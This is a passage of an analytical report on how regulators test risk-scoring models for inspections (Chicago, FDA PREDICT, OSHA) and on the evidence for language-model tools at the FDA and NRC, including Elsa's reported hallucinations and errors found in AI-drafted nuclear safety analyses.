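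This predictor helped the model in a narrow sense, since 43 of the 99 restaurants in the test data last visited by purple inspectors had a critical violation, about three times the usual rate. These inspectors may have covered riskier restaurants or been stricter. If strict inspectors often returned to the same restaurants, the model was partly predicting their strictness. Kannan and colleagues recommended dropping the predictor because restaurants cannot choose their inspectors.

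In the city's simulation, the model found restaurants with critical violations 7.4 days earlier on average. The simulation used 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014 and assumed that a violation found on one day would have been present on any other day in that period. This assumption is doubtful for food-temperature violations because they were more common in summer.

The results after 2015 do not show whether the model worked. Inspectors found critical violations more often on routine visits, as the city would have hoped. But they also found them more often on complaint visits, even though earlier detection should have left fewer problems for customers to report. Better training for inspectors or a change in which restaurants were open could explain both increases. City staff told the researchers that changes made after feedback from the state health department might also be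 responsible.

A rising hit rate (the share of inspections that find a violation) is an ambiguous measure of success, because it may mean that inspectors are choosing the right restaurants to inspect or that restaurants are getting worse.

### Records that reflect past attention

Chicago eventually inspects all its restaurants, but many regulators never inspect most of the sites or shipments they oversee. FDA physically examines only about 1% of imported food each year. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed FDA's PREDICT system in *Imported Food Safety* (2016). In data from fiscal years 2012 to 2014, food with a higher PREDICT score was more likely to be examined and more likely to break safety or labelling rules.

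A working score should produce this result, but it is little evidence about the food that nobody examined. The result also counts labelling errors as violations, so it doesn't measure danger directly. The score partly reflects paperwork, since FDA has told importers that poor or missing data will raise the scores of their later shipments. That gives importers a reason to be careful, but it may also lead inspectors to examine harmless food with a badly completed form.

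FDA's own 2013 evaluation of PREDICT produced 24 recommendations. By August 2017, the agency had only started work on measures to track the system's performance continuously and on a way to test new rules with live data. A new customs system had helped raise the share of imports cleared automatically from 26% in 2014 to 62% in 2016, so wrongly low scores mattered more.

Selective inspection can also distort the next version of a score. Suppose two districts each have 100 sites, and 10% of the sites in each break the rules. Inspectors visit 80 sites in the first district and 20 in the second, and find 8 and 2 violations. A model trained on the number of violations would rate the first district four times as risky, and officials following it would send even more inspectors there. Using violations per visit would fix this example, but it would not help with sites nobody has visited, or where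 inspectors went only to sites that already looked suspicious. In Hangzhou, officials took no samples from fresh food shops under the AI-guided plan, so if they kept to it they would never learn whether those shops had become less safe.

The usual remedy is to inspect some sites at random, as FDA does in some of its import surveillance. In the example of 10,000 sites, suppose the regulator can make 1,070 visits and moves 107 of them from flagged sites to randomly chosen unflagged ones. It would miss about 8 dangerous sites it would otherwise have found, and would find one through the random visits only about every four years.

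Random visits also provide information slowly. If all 107 found no dangerous sites, the regulator could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 2.8% of unflagged sites were dangerous, which could still mean about 250 sites. It would learn faster by also recording more common faults on those visits, such as overdue maintenance, and checking whether sites with low scores have fewer of them.

### From violations to injuries

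Finding more violations helps only if inspections lead firms to improve. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (2026) pooled five studies and estimated that inspections cut the risk of non-compliance by about a third, but the studies varied greatly and the 95% interval ran from a 55% reduction to a 1% increase.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a programme from 1999 to 2014 that allows a much better test. Each year it surveyed tens of thousands of workplaces in hazardous industries and put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a priority list. The next 7,000 or so went on a second list. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software chose at random which ones to visit, so the workplaces not chosen formed a fair comparison group.

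Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each OSHA inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries (those causing days away from work) over five years, a 9% reduction. A passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) values the benefit at about $125,000 per inspection, or 35 times its cost to OSHA.

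The researchers then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections but different targets.

| Workplaces that OSHA would inspect | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Those with the most injuries in past records | 1.9 times as many |
| Those with the most predicted injuries | 2.1 times as many |
| Those where an inspection should prevent the most injuries | 2.2 times as many |

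The first rule needs no machine learning. It averages four years of records, so one unlucky year matters less than in OSHA's method, which used a single year's injury rate, as Conversable Economist points out. The rule achieves about three-quarters of the largest gain and is much easier to explain to a board or an employer. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) puts that largest gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade. Some of the models' gain probably came from larger workplaces, because the models predicted numbers of injuries, whereas OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers.

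OSHA never used these alternative lists, so the gains are estimates. But the estimates rest on the measured effects of random inspections, and the researchers tested their models on workplaces not used for training. In another test, they trained the models only on lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to lists from 2007 to 2010. The benefits were similar, so the result does not depend on data OSHA would have lacked at the time.

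A more serious weakness is that employers reported their own injuries. An inspection might lead an employer to keep fuller records, which would hide some of the benefit, or to report fewer injuries to avoid another visit. Johnson and colleagues therefore focused on serious injuries, which employers report more reliably. OSHA audited a random sample of survey responses and also put some workplaces that reported very low injury rates on its inspection lists to check their figures. Other regulators that build scores from firms' own data could run similar checks.

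### Common injuries and rare disasters

The OSHA study could detect a 9% change in serious injuries because they were common, with about 27 expected over five years at an average workplace on the lists. It could not have detected a similar change in disasters. Suppose each workplace had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal explosion each year. The study followed about 7,000 cases in which the software had assigned a workplace to inspection and 9,000 in which it had not. Over five years, we would expect between four and five explosions in the uninspected group. In the inspected group, we would expect between three and four if inspections had no effect and about two if they halved the risk, a difference that chance could easily produce.

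Workplaces with the most injuries are not necessarily the most likely to explode. A chemical plant may have few back injuries but a badly corroded pipe. A score meant to prevent explosions would need to predict events more closely linked to them, such as leaks or failed relief valves.

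## How medicines and nuclear regulators use language models today

Language model summaries, unlike ranking scores, are rarely tested against later findings. Most public evidence about these tools at the FDA and the NRC comes from officials who promote them and from staff who talk to reporters anonymously. Searches for more evidence may need to cover two terms, because US agencies have been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", since an executive order in September 2026. Both terms refer to the same technologies, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026).

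### Elsa's first months at the FDA

In May 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said he was "blown away" by a pilot of generative AI with scientific reviewers. The FDA set a deadline of 30 June for extending AI to all its centres. It launched Elsa, a tool built on Anthropic's model Claude, four weeks early. The FDA's list of uses included summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, speeding up reviews of trial plans and identifying priority targets for inspection.

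Makary's evidence of the benefit was one reviewer's report of doing in six minutes what used to take two to three days (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). The six minutes presumably covered only producing the answer. If checking it took a day, the tool would still save half to two-thirds of the time, rather than the 99% the anecdote suggests.

Two senior officials told Al-Faruque that when they asked Elsa who ran the agency, it named a former commissioner. The model's public data ended in April 2024. A reviewer had a better experience after uploading test reports and asking Elsa about them, finding "two minor mistakes" when checking the answers. Without the number of answers, the error rate can't be calculated.

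In July 2025, CNN spoke to six current and former FDA employees about Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool. Gizmodo reports that three had found it helpful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries, but three said it made up studies. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one employee said, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. Futurism reports that another complained of losing time to the extra vigilance Elsa required.

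Six people's accounts are too few to show how often Elsa failed, since about 6,000 employees were using it each week by late June. But their complaint is plausible because language models are known for this kind of error, and the agency's AI chief, Jeremy Walsh, conceded that Elsa was no different from many others, as reported in The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. The good and bad accounts may also describe different uses, since a model is less likely to invent a study when it answers from uploaded test reports than when it answers from what it learned in training.

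### What a forced citation can guarantee

At a conference in June 2025, Walsh said that the FDA had designed parts of Elsa to force citations when staff worked on documents, and that it therefore "can't hallucinate". Walsh later clarified that this applied only to document libraries, and that when staff weren't using one, Elsa could hallucinate like any other language model.

Even the narrower claim is too strong. Software can require a citation after every statement and check that the cited document exists, but the statement can still be false.

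| What goes wrong | Does a link to a real document prevent it? | How a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa cites a study that does not exist | Yes, if software checks the link | Open the link |
| The study exists but does not support the statement | No | Read the cited passage |
| The document is an old version | No | Compare its date with the official file |
| Elsa leaves out a relevant document | No | Search by another route |

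Elsa's on-screen notices were more cautious than Walsh's comments. They stated that Elsa could make mistakes, that staff should verify its responses and that only human experts should make regulatory decisions. Walsh also argued that several layers of staff review the FDA's work before it goes out. Those layers would help much less if every reviewer worked from the same faulty summary.

### When the tool chooses the documents

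At first Elsa could not search the FDA's files. One reviewer said the agency did not want Anthropic's engineers to see them, according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*. Staff had to upload documents themselves, and Elsa could not answer basic questions such as how many times a company had applied for approval.

In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and announced HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 sources of applications and submissions. The agency also began connecting Elsa to HALO so that staff could query the data without uploading documents for each chat. Elsa 4.0 can also read scanned pages, draw charts and run custom agents that staff set up for particular tasks.

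A reviewer who uploads five test reports knows which documents the model can use for its answer. With retrieval, the reviewer enters only a question, and the software chooses a limited number of passages to give the model. A document that the search misses has no effect on the answer, and the reviewer may never learn that it exists.

*US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant. The evidence may include earlier submissions, clearances for similar devices, clinical trials and reports of injuries, all in different systems. Suppose that 12 documents mention fractures of such implants and the search has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It would find all 12 only 28% of the time. The answer could omit the most important fracture report even if every citation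 in it was accurate.

A search might miss that report because its writer used the word "breakage" or the software misread a faint scan. Access rules could also hide it. In *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*, Eglovitch (2026) reports that an FDA official described HALO's data as "compartmentalized and segmented by center". This protects confidential files, but a reviewer who gets no results needs to know whether nothing matched or access rules hid the matches.

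People also miss documents, especially when they have to search several systems by hand, so HALO may well be an improvement. The FDA could test this by taking completed reviews for which staff carefully assembled the evidence, asking Elsa the same questions, and counting what staff and Elsa each missed. For a question such as how many applications a company has filed, an ordinary database query is a better check on Elsa's answer than reading the cited passages.

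The FDA says its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". That is believable when a reviewer has uploaded five reports, but much less so when software has searched dozens of systems. Checking the inputs would then include looking for what the search missed, which would mean repeating the search by hand every time. A more realistic approach would be to measure how often the search misses documents, and to save the question, the retrieved passages and the model version with each important answer so that an auditor could trace how it was produced.

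Athni also warns that errors could spread through a connected system. For example, if a reviewer saved a faulty AI-written summary in the document store, a later search might retrieve it as evidence. The agency could reduce this risk by labelling AI-written documents and excluding them from searches by default.

The FDA's use of AI affects inspections as well as paperwork. Makary said AI was helping to identify low-risk facilities for a trial of one-day inspections, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). If the AI wrongly rates a factory as low risk, inspectors have less time to discover the mistake. Officials said AI was not making regulatory decisions, but they did not rule out letting it do so in the future.

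### When the supplier's model changes

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Clinical Leader, 2026). The health department, which includes the FDA, told its employees they could no longer use Claude (Fierce Biotech, *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*). According to NOTUS, a notice on an internal FDA website said that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's primary model, though both models were still available at that point. One FDA employee doubted that Gemini would be an adequate replacement.

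The order was unrelated to Elsa's accuracy, but because of it, Gemini replaced Claude as the model that writes Elsa's answers. The reviewer's check that found two minor mistakes, for instance, tested Elsa with Claude, so it is weak evidence of how accurate Elsa is with Gemini. The FDA's announcement of Elsa 4.0 does not mention the change of model or any comparison of the two models.

How much a regulator retests a tool after changing its model should depend on how staff use it. A tool that writes meeting notes needs little retesting. If reviewers use the tool to find evidence of side effects, the regulator should run the same set of questions with known answers through the old and new models while both are available.

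Suppose Claude answers 184 of 200 questions correctly and Gemini answers 186. Gemini might have corrected 12 of Claude's errors and made 10 new ones, all on scanned tables. Staff who had learned to trust Elsa with scanned tables would be worse off after the change despite the higher total, which would be clear only from comparing individual answers.

Testers should first give the old and new models the same retrieved passages, so that they can separate the effect of the new model from the effect of changes in search. The FDA changed Elsa's model and began connecting HALO within a few months, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not show which change had made Elsa's answers better or worse. Staff would also need to retest instructions and custom agents written for the old model.

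A record of which model produced each answer would let reviewers recheck important work that was unfinished when the model was switched. The regulator also has to check security and record-keeping. The lawyers Chew and Yang warn in *Navigating Elsa's AI Transition* (2026) that a move to a new cloud environment could change security certifications and rules on how long records are kept. Until the tests are finished, the regulator could limit the new model to low-stakes tasks, much as US bank supervisors advise for models a bank has not yet validated.

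Regulators should test updates from the same supplier too. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, told MeriTalk that technology was changing so fast that she was comfortable planning only about six months ahead. At that pace, a regulator needs a test it can repeat with little time and expense.

### SimplifAI and Copilot at the NRC

In August 2023, the NRC reported that it had no AI uses (NRC, *Inventory of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases*, 2023). Two years later it launched SimplifAI, an internal chatbot that uses an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents. Its developers built in background such as the agency's mission and regulatory principles, so staff don't have to supply it with each question (FedScoop, *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026). Staff can use SimplifAI with non-public information because it runs within the agency's own environment.

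Licensing staff also use Microsoft's Copilot to look for precedents and compare documents, according to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* page. It also describes a pilot that used the agency's internal AI tool to review an application for a uranium enrichment facility, but gives no results. Precedent searches carry the same risk as HALO. Sall said the NRC had been filling gaps in the labels and catalogues of its document library, and a search that relies on a missing label can miss the only contrary decision.

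Slides from the NRC list acceptance reviews and pilots of AI agents among its AI plans for 2026. An acceptance review determines whether an application is complete enough for technical review, so the planned use is a real counterpart of the completeness tool discussed earlier.

The agency's public AI inventory shows little of this. As of January 2026, the NRC listed four entries. SimplifAI and Copilot were in use, while a shared government AI service and a test of ChatGPT and Gemini were in preparation. The health department listed nearly 450 uses. Sall told FedScoop that the NRC had "a lot of different use cases" but had "rolled them up", and that most were pilots.

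Short inventories are easier to read but can obscure large differences in how tools are used. An entry called "Text Retrieval and Generation" could cover both finding a travel form and finding precedents for a reactor licence. The NRC's inventory also leaves out research, such as its project on using machine learning to inform inspection planning. Outsiders would learn more from a list showing which decisions each tool informs and who checks its output.

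### Did AI take months off reactor reviews?

In June 2026 Sall said that AI was shortening the NRC's reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Testing this claim requires an estimate of how long the same reviews would have taken without AI, but the NRC's published figures compare six reviews with their planned schedules.

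| Review | Planned months | Actual months | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| Columbia-class submarine propulsion plant | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| NuScale US460 design | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 | 18 | 9 |

Before it launched SimplifAI, the NRC finished both Hermes reviews, the Abilene Christian review and the NuScale review one to four months ahead of schedule. SimplifAI was available for only about the last four months of the Kemmerer review, so it is unlikely to explain most of the nine months saved.

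A planned schedule is also a weak baseline, because a generous plan is easy to beat. The NRC has since begun cutting its estimates of review time by at least 15%. With a 15% cut, a review once planned for 20 months is planned for 17. If it takes 18 months, it is two months early under the old plan and one month late under the new one, and neither figure measures the effect of AI.

Many other things changed at the same time. An executive order in May 2025 set deadlines of 12 or 18 months for licensing decisions. The NRC also began drafting safety evaluations earlier, reused environmental work from Hermes 1 for Hermes 2, and restricted its advisory committee's reviews to novel or noteworthy issues. *Efficiency in Motion* (2026), a set of NRC slides, links shorter reviews and lower effort to revised schedules, meetings before applications, and a graded approach that spends less effort on simpler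 or less risky cases. In fuel-facility licensing, which covers enrichment plants, on-time completion had already risen from 85% to 95% over five years after 36 process changes.

AI may still have saved months on some reviews, but this can't be established from schedules alone because new reactors are too few and too different for a good comparison. The NRC could instead give reviewers the tool for a random half of routine licence changes. For example, if these reviews took 10 months on average, with a standard deviation of 3 months, detecting a saving of one month would require about 140 reviews in each group. Timing single tasks, such as finding precedents, would give an answer sooner.

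Any such trial should also count what reviewers miss. *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, wants to judge AI by whether inspectors spend less time on administration and reviewers find information faster, without any loss of quality. This is better than counting AI tools. But time is much easier to measure than quality, so a board could well receive a figure for hours saved and only a reassurance about errors.

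### Lessons from other nuclear regulators

Besides calling for success criteria, participants in the NEA's March 2026 workshop wanted each regulator to have procedures and guidance for its own use of AI. They regarded human expertise as essential and found that well-scoped tasks and projects worked best. These are the views of people who run such projects, and the NEA's summary contains no measurements. The NEA says it will publish a brochure on the findings, difficulties and good practices.

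General assistants such as Elsa and SimplifAI are harder to test than tools with a narrow scope. A regulator can use old applications to test a tool that finds missing fire analyses, but nobody can write a test for every question that thousands of employees might ask a general assistant. The regulator could still pick out the few uses that matter most for safety and test those separately.

Participants also suggested that regulators run models on their own computers to protect sensitive data. A regulator that does this can also keep the same version until it has tested a replacement, but it needs staff to run, secure and update the system.

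### Fewer staff and shorter deadlines

The agencies have a strong practical case for these tools. Murphy's *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026) reports that the Trump administration wants to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050 and cut approval times for new reactors to 18 months. Meanwhile, GAO's *Nuclear Power* reports that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026. A tool that quickly finds old decisions could help new employees learn what their predecessors knew. NRC officials say that using SimplifAI is optional and that people still make the decisions.

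The FDA has a similar staff shortage. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some, and the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). The FDA also receives 12,000 freedom-of-information requests a year, and one official said AI had helped it process them 85% more efficiently. That could mean 85% less time per request, or it could mean 85% more requests per hour, which would cut the time per request by only 46%.

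However, the staff shortage leaves fewer of the people best able to check the tools. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, and that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks" (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, 2026). An experienced reviewer who worked on a precedent may notice if SimplifAI leaves it out. A new employee gains more from the tool but is less likely to notice the omission.

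Deadlines can also make it hard for reviewers to refuse optional AI tools. A reviewer with less time and fewer colleagues than before may feel obliged to use AI and tempted to check its output only lightly. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a House committee in April 2026 that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools.

Athni worries that reviewers who rely on AI summaries will see less of the original evidence and gradually lose the ability to spot errors. This concern is not a finding about Elsa, though researchers have begun testing the idea in other settings. Reviewers may also receive more AI-written material, since the Department of Energy (2026) has demonstrated AI tools for preparing reactor licence applications.

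Responsibility for the tools at the FDA has also become less clear. Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had all left by July 2026, when a former FDA AI official told Bilodeau that the leadership and governance of AI across the agency were unclear. Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that the acting commissioner who followed Makary then resigned, effective 4 December. The NRC has a chief AI officer and is combining its AI, data and investment boards, but the White House proposed a 24.2% cut in funding for the NRC's inspector general, which independently audits the agency.

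Neither the FDA's launch announcements for Elsa nor the NRC's inventory gives an error rate, and the GAO's 2026 review of the NRC covered staffing, not AI. The FDA employees who said Elsa had invented studies did not establish that any of those studies had affected a final decision. To find out, an auditor would need to know which decisions reviewers had used Elsa for and what output it had given them.

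## Tests of language models on safety and licensing documents

No error rates have been published for Elsa or SimplifAI, so the closest evidence comes from tests of other language-model tools on safety documents. Most of these tests concern tools that draft an applicant's documents, and far fewer concern tools that help a regulator assess them. Good results in drafting do not carry over to assessment. If a drafting tool gets the leak rate of a containment building wrong, the applicant's engineers and then the regulator's reviewers can still catch the mistake, but there may be no further check if an assessment tool overlooks it.

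Idaho National Laboratory (2025) has studied whether language models can interpret a plant's technical specifications to help its owner decide whether a change needs a licence amendment. The regulator, the NRC, has a tool called Project Manager Companion that checks whether a new application addresses the required elements. In its slides, the agency recommends the tool for routine, administrative tasks.

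### A 208-page draft in a day

The US Department of Energy can authorise demonstration reactors, but a commercial reactor needs an NRC licence, which requires different documents. In a trial announced in March 2026, the Department and its partners used Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, to convert the preliminary safety analysis of a generic high-temperature gas reactor from the Department's format into a document for an NRC licence application. Experts wrote instructions for each step, including a rule that the output should contain only statements the tool could support with a citation.

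Gordian took about a day to produce 208 pages, equivalent to one chapter of a licence application, which would typically take a team four to six weeks. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the specialist who reviewed the result called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is the first version of an engineering document, which later versions correct and extend. The review is respectable for a draft, but it is one person's opinion rather than a count of errors.

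The day covers only generating the text, not the time experts spent writing instructions or the time someone would need to check the draft. At half an hour a page, checking would take one specialist about two and a half weeks. The saving could still be large, because the work usually takes a whole team four to six weeks.

The source analysis was preliminary and had gaps, so the draft had them too. A department spokesperson called this "a direct reflection of the inputs, not a failure of the tool". That is fair, since no drafting tool can supply an analysis that nobody has done, but a good draft should mark every gap. The Department of Energy says Gordian identified missing information "comprehensively", yet neither its announcement nor the Nuclear News article reports how many gaps the tool missed. Testers would need a source document with known gaps to measure this.

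The spokesperson also said that Gordian needed refinement in distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. The distinction matters because an accident analysis starts from the top of the operating range and compares the result with the safety limit. In an invented example, a reactor's coolant normally leaves the core at 700 to 750°C, and the fuel may suffer damage above a safety limit of 900°C. If a pump failure adds 120°C, the coolant reaches 870°C and the fuel survives.

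A draft that gave 900°C as the top of the operating range would allow operators to run the reactor at 890°C. The same pump failure would then take the coolant to 1,010°C. The opposite mistake, giving 750°C as the safety limit, could force a shutdown over a harmless fluctuation.

Such errors are hard to find because both numbers appear in the source documents. Software that checks whether a cited figure exists would accept either one, so a reviewer has to know what each number is for.

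### What specialists found in an earlier draft

Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, describe the errors from an earlier test at Idaho National Laboratory in more detail. They used a pre-release Microsoft tool running GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to draft the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a generic gas reactor inside a test facility for reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat.

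Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter found a stated power of 600 megawatts, 30 times what the facility could handle. The draft included boric acid control and emergency cooling systems that belong to other types of reactor, and in places it contained remarks that the software's AI agents had exchanged while writing.

The team then also generated one section with two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The design document set a maximum leak rate of 5,500 cubic centimetres a second for the containment building. Both newer models reported this correctly, but the GPT-4o tool gave 10,500, a figure that no source supported. Across four quality measures, each scored out of 5, the GPT-4o tool averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Claude averaged 5. GPT-5.2 lost marks partly because it left out the reactor's emergency shutdown system.

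The age of the model may explain only part of the gap. The Microsoft tool searched the documents with a 2022 component that could not process tables or images, whereas the team ran the newer models in their makers' own chatbots. A fairer comparison would use the same search component for all three models.

Search settings also affected the draft. When the team let the tool use loosely related passages, the draft included features that are common at nuclear sites but had no clear basis in the documents, such as a secondary control centre. When they allowed only the closest matches, the draft left out the building's wind and snow loads. They seem to have tried most settings only once, and the output varies from run to run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

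The analysts estimated that even this flawed chapter would save about half the time needed to write one by hand, but nobody timed the work, and the team had no finished chapter in the same format for comparison. In its plan for the test, *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), the department's National Reactor Innovation Center (NRIC) puts the potential saving at "as much as 50%" in both drafting and regulatory review. The Department of Energy repeated that claim when it announced the Gordian trial, but neither trial measured any effect on a regulator's review time.

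### AI agents for questions and answers

*Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, that an applicant's AI agent and a regulator's AI agent settle simple questions directly. Currently, when NRC reviewers need more from an applicant, they can send a formal request for additional information, and each round typically takes 60 to 90 days. Under the proposal, every message between the agents would go into a permanent record, agents would have to cite sources for technical claims, and a named person would have to sign any legally binding act. The researchers accept that the record can still be wrong, and that a signed hallucination would stay in it permanently.

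Researchers had a language model classify 1,236 documents from NRC reviews of advanced reactors to estimate how much of the correspondence AI agents could handle. The model labelled 95% as having no blocking issue. A blocking issue is something outside the correspondence, such as a wait for NRC guidance or a supplier's data, so a question without one may still need weeks of engineering. In the researchers' cost model, 57% of questions are complex and take 120 hours each, and 12% are routine.

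| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 95% of documents have no blocking issue | A language model's labels on real documents |
| 4,000 formal questions per review | Past NRC reviews of reactor designs |
| $89 million and 42 months without AI | A reconstruction, not the accounts of an actual review |
| AI replaces 53–80% of the labour on complex questions | The researchers' own estimates |
| $21–44 million and 15 months with agents on both sides | A calculation from the estimates above and assumed delays |
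| Two rounds of questions answered in under two minutes | A working pilot in a mock review |

The headline saving of 50–77% is simulated. In the middle scenario, complex questions account for about 80% of the $61 million saved, while routine and standard questions together contribute only $2.6 million. The two-minute exchange in the pilot was much simpler than those complex questions. It was a request for the settings and test results of fault-detection software. Dave and colleagues give no error rate for the agents' answers.

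The 15-month schedule is based on the assumption that specialists can review 12.5 drafts a day on complex questions and three a day on novel ones. If they reviewed half as many, the same formulas would give almost 20 months, which is longer than the 18-month limit in the 2025 executive order.

*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026, compares the middle scenario's $28 million with the $500 million that the reactor company NuScale spent on its design application. NuScale's figure covers the whole application, while the model covers only the handling of formal questions, so the comparison overstates the saving at 94%. A saving of $61 million would be about 12% of NuScale's cost.

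### The case against generative AI in licensing

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, argue that those who promise faster drafting misunderstand the purpose of licensing documents. British principles require the operator of a nuclear site to demonstrate "effective understanding and control" of its hazards. The documents record people's reasoning as they looked for hazards and compared designs. For example, an engineer writing a fire analysis may discover that the cables for two backup pumps run through the same room. If software writes the analysis, people may miss this problem, however good the text looks.

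They also expect many errors to be subtle. A model can write a passage that looks compliant but misstates a dose limit or leaves out a condition, and reviewers may trust it too readily. They argue that reviewing passages carefully enough to catch such errors would probably take more work than writing the document without AI, and cite an experiment in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* draws on their report to call for a federal ban.

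In the NASA paper *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that language models can write or criticise the structured arguments in a safety case. They found 14 works, eight of which described a study of how well the models performed.

Four studies asked language models about topics such as the notation for drawing an argument. The answers are in online manuals, so a model could repeat them without being able to build a sound argument. Six tested whether a model could reproduce something people had already written. In one, a model looked for objections to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully matched more than half of the objections people had listed. But the examples in these studies were much smaller than a real safety case, and they came from papers older than the models,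 which may have been trained on them.

Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated that the tools work. They also doubted that the tools would save much effort, because the hard part of a safety argument is the thinking, and automation may save only some typing. They added that supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and that researchers do not know how well people supervise models. If models only learn common patterns of objection, a checklist of those patterns might serve reviewers just as well.

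### Replies and newer results

One reply is that critics should compare AI with real engineers, who also write poor safety cases. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, suggested that engineers must justify using AI now but may one day have to justify not using it. Bloomfield also distinguishes the struggle that makes a safety case good from the struggle people overcome to produce one. This distinction helps narrow Guerra and Khlaaf's objection. Working out whether two pumps can fail together is useful struggle, while converting a finished analysis into the NRC's format, which was Gordian's task, is closer to the second kind.

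A presentation to the Software Certification Consortium (2025) argued for using language models as critics because safety cases can be large, informal and error-prone, and models can analyse them cheaply. A model that suggests objections to a reviewer who has already read the safety case does not alter the applicant's reasoning. In response to the NASA review, Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, proposes restricting models to verifiable sources. That should reduce invented facts, but it would not prevent a model from confusing a genuine safety limit with a genuine operating range.

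Some of the accuracy figures in *Fission for Algorithms* are out of date. GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50% in a 2024 test of short factual questions, which they answered from memory. Licensing tools answer from documents, and GPT-5.2 and a newer Claude model both got full marks for factual correctness on the section that Sinha Roy and colleagues tested. Claude cited a document and section number for each piece of technical information, while GPT-5.2 listed its sources but did not link them to particular claims. One section is too small a sample to give an error rate, but it shows that the 2024 scores are a poor guide to current tools.

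Results on harder tasks are more mixed. *AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads design documents and prepares the input for a reactor simulation. In four test cases, the agent used all the data from structured files but extracted only about 88% of the required data from PDF text. It identified missing data and marked the values it had assumed, so an engineer could correct them before running the simulation.

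Finding errors in someone else's work seems harder still. In Song's 2026 experiment, described earlier, two models from different developers together missed 43% of the planted errors, even though they were checking code and teaching material rather than a reactor's safety analysis.

High exam scores would not be enough to show that a language model can review licensing documents. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) presents strong performance on the operators' exam as meaningful evidence of expertise. But the NRC publishes past exams, so models may have trained on them. Reviewing an application also requires skills other than knowing how a reactor works, such as noticing that page 140 contradicts page 12.

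Guerra and Khlaaf's argument about understanding still holds after all these improvements, because it does not depend on error rates. A company could submit a flawless document that none of its engineers could explain. Their argument about subtle errors also still holds, although such errors are probably less common than in 2024.

The prediction about cost is still unresolved. The programmers in the cited experiment used tools from early 2025, and neither the Gordian trial nor the Idaho test timed drafting and review together. The applicant saves time on drafting, but if its engineers miss an error, the regulator's staff have to find it and ask about it, which may add another 60 to 90 days.

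### An acceptance test for a regulator

A regulator could test an assessment tool on documents whose flaws it already knows. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for planning such evaluations in nuclear power. The Department of Energy plans both a scoring rubric for Gordian and an AI agent that would check AI-written documents against NRC guidance. The agent would also need testing, since it would itself be an assessment tool.

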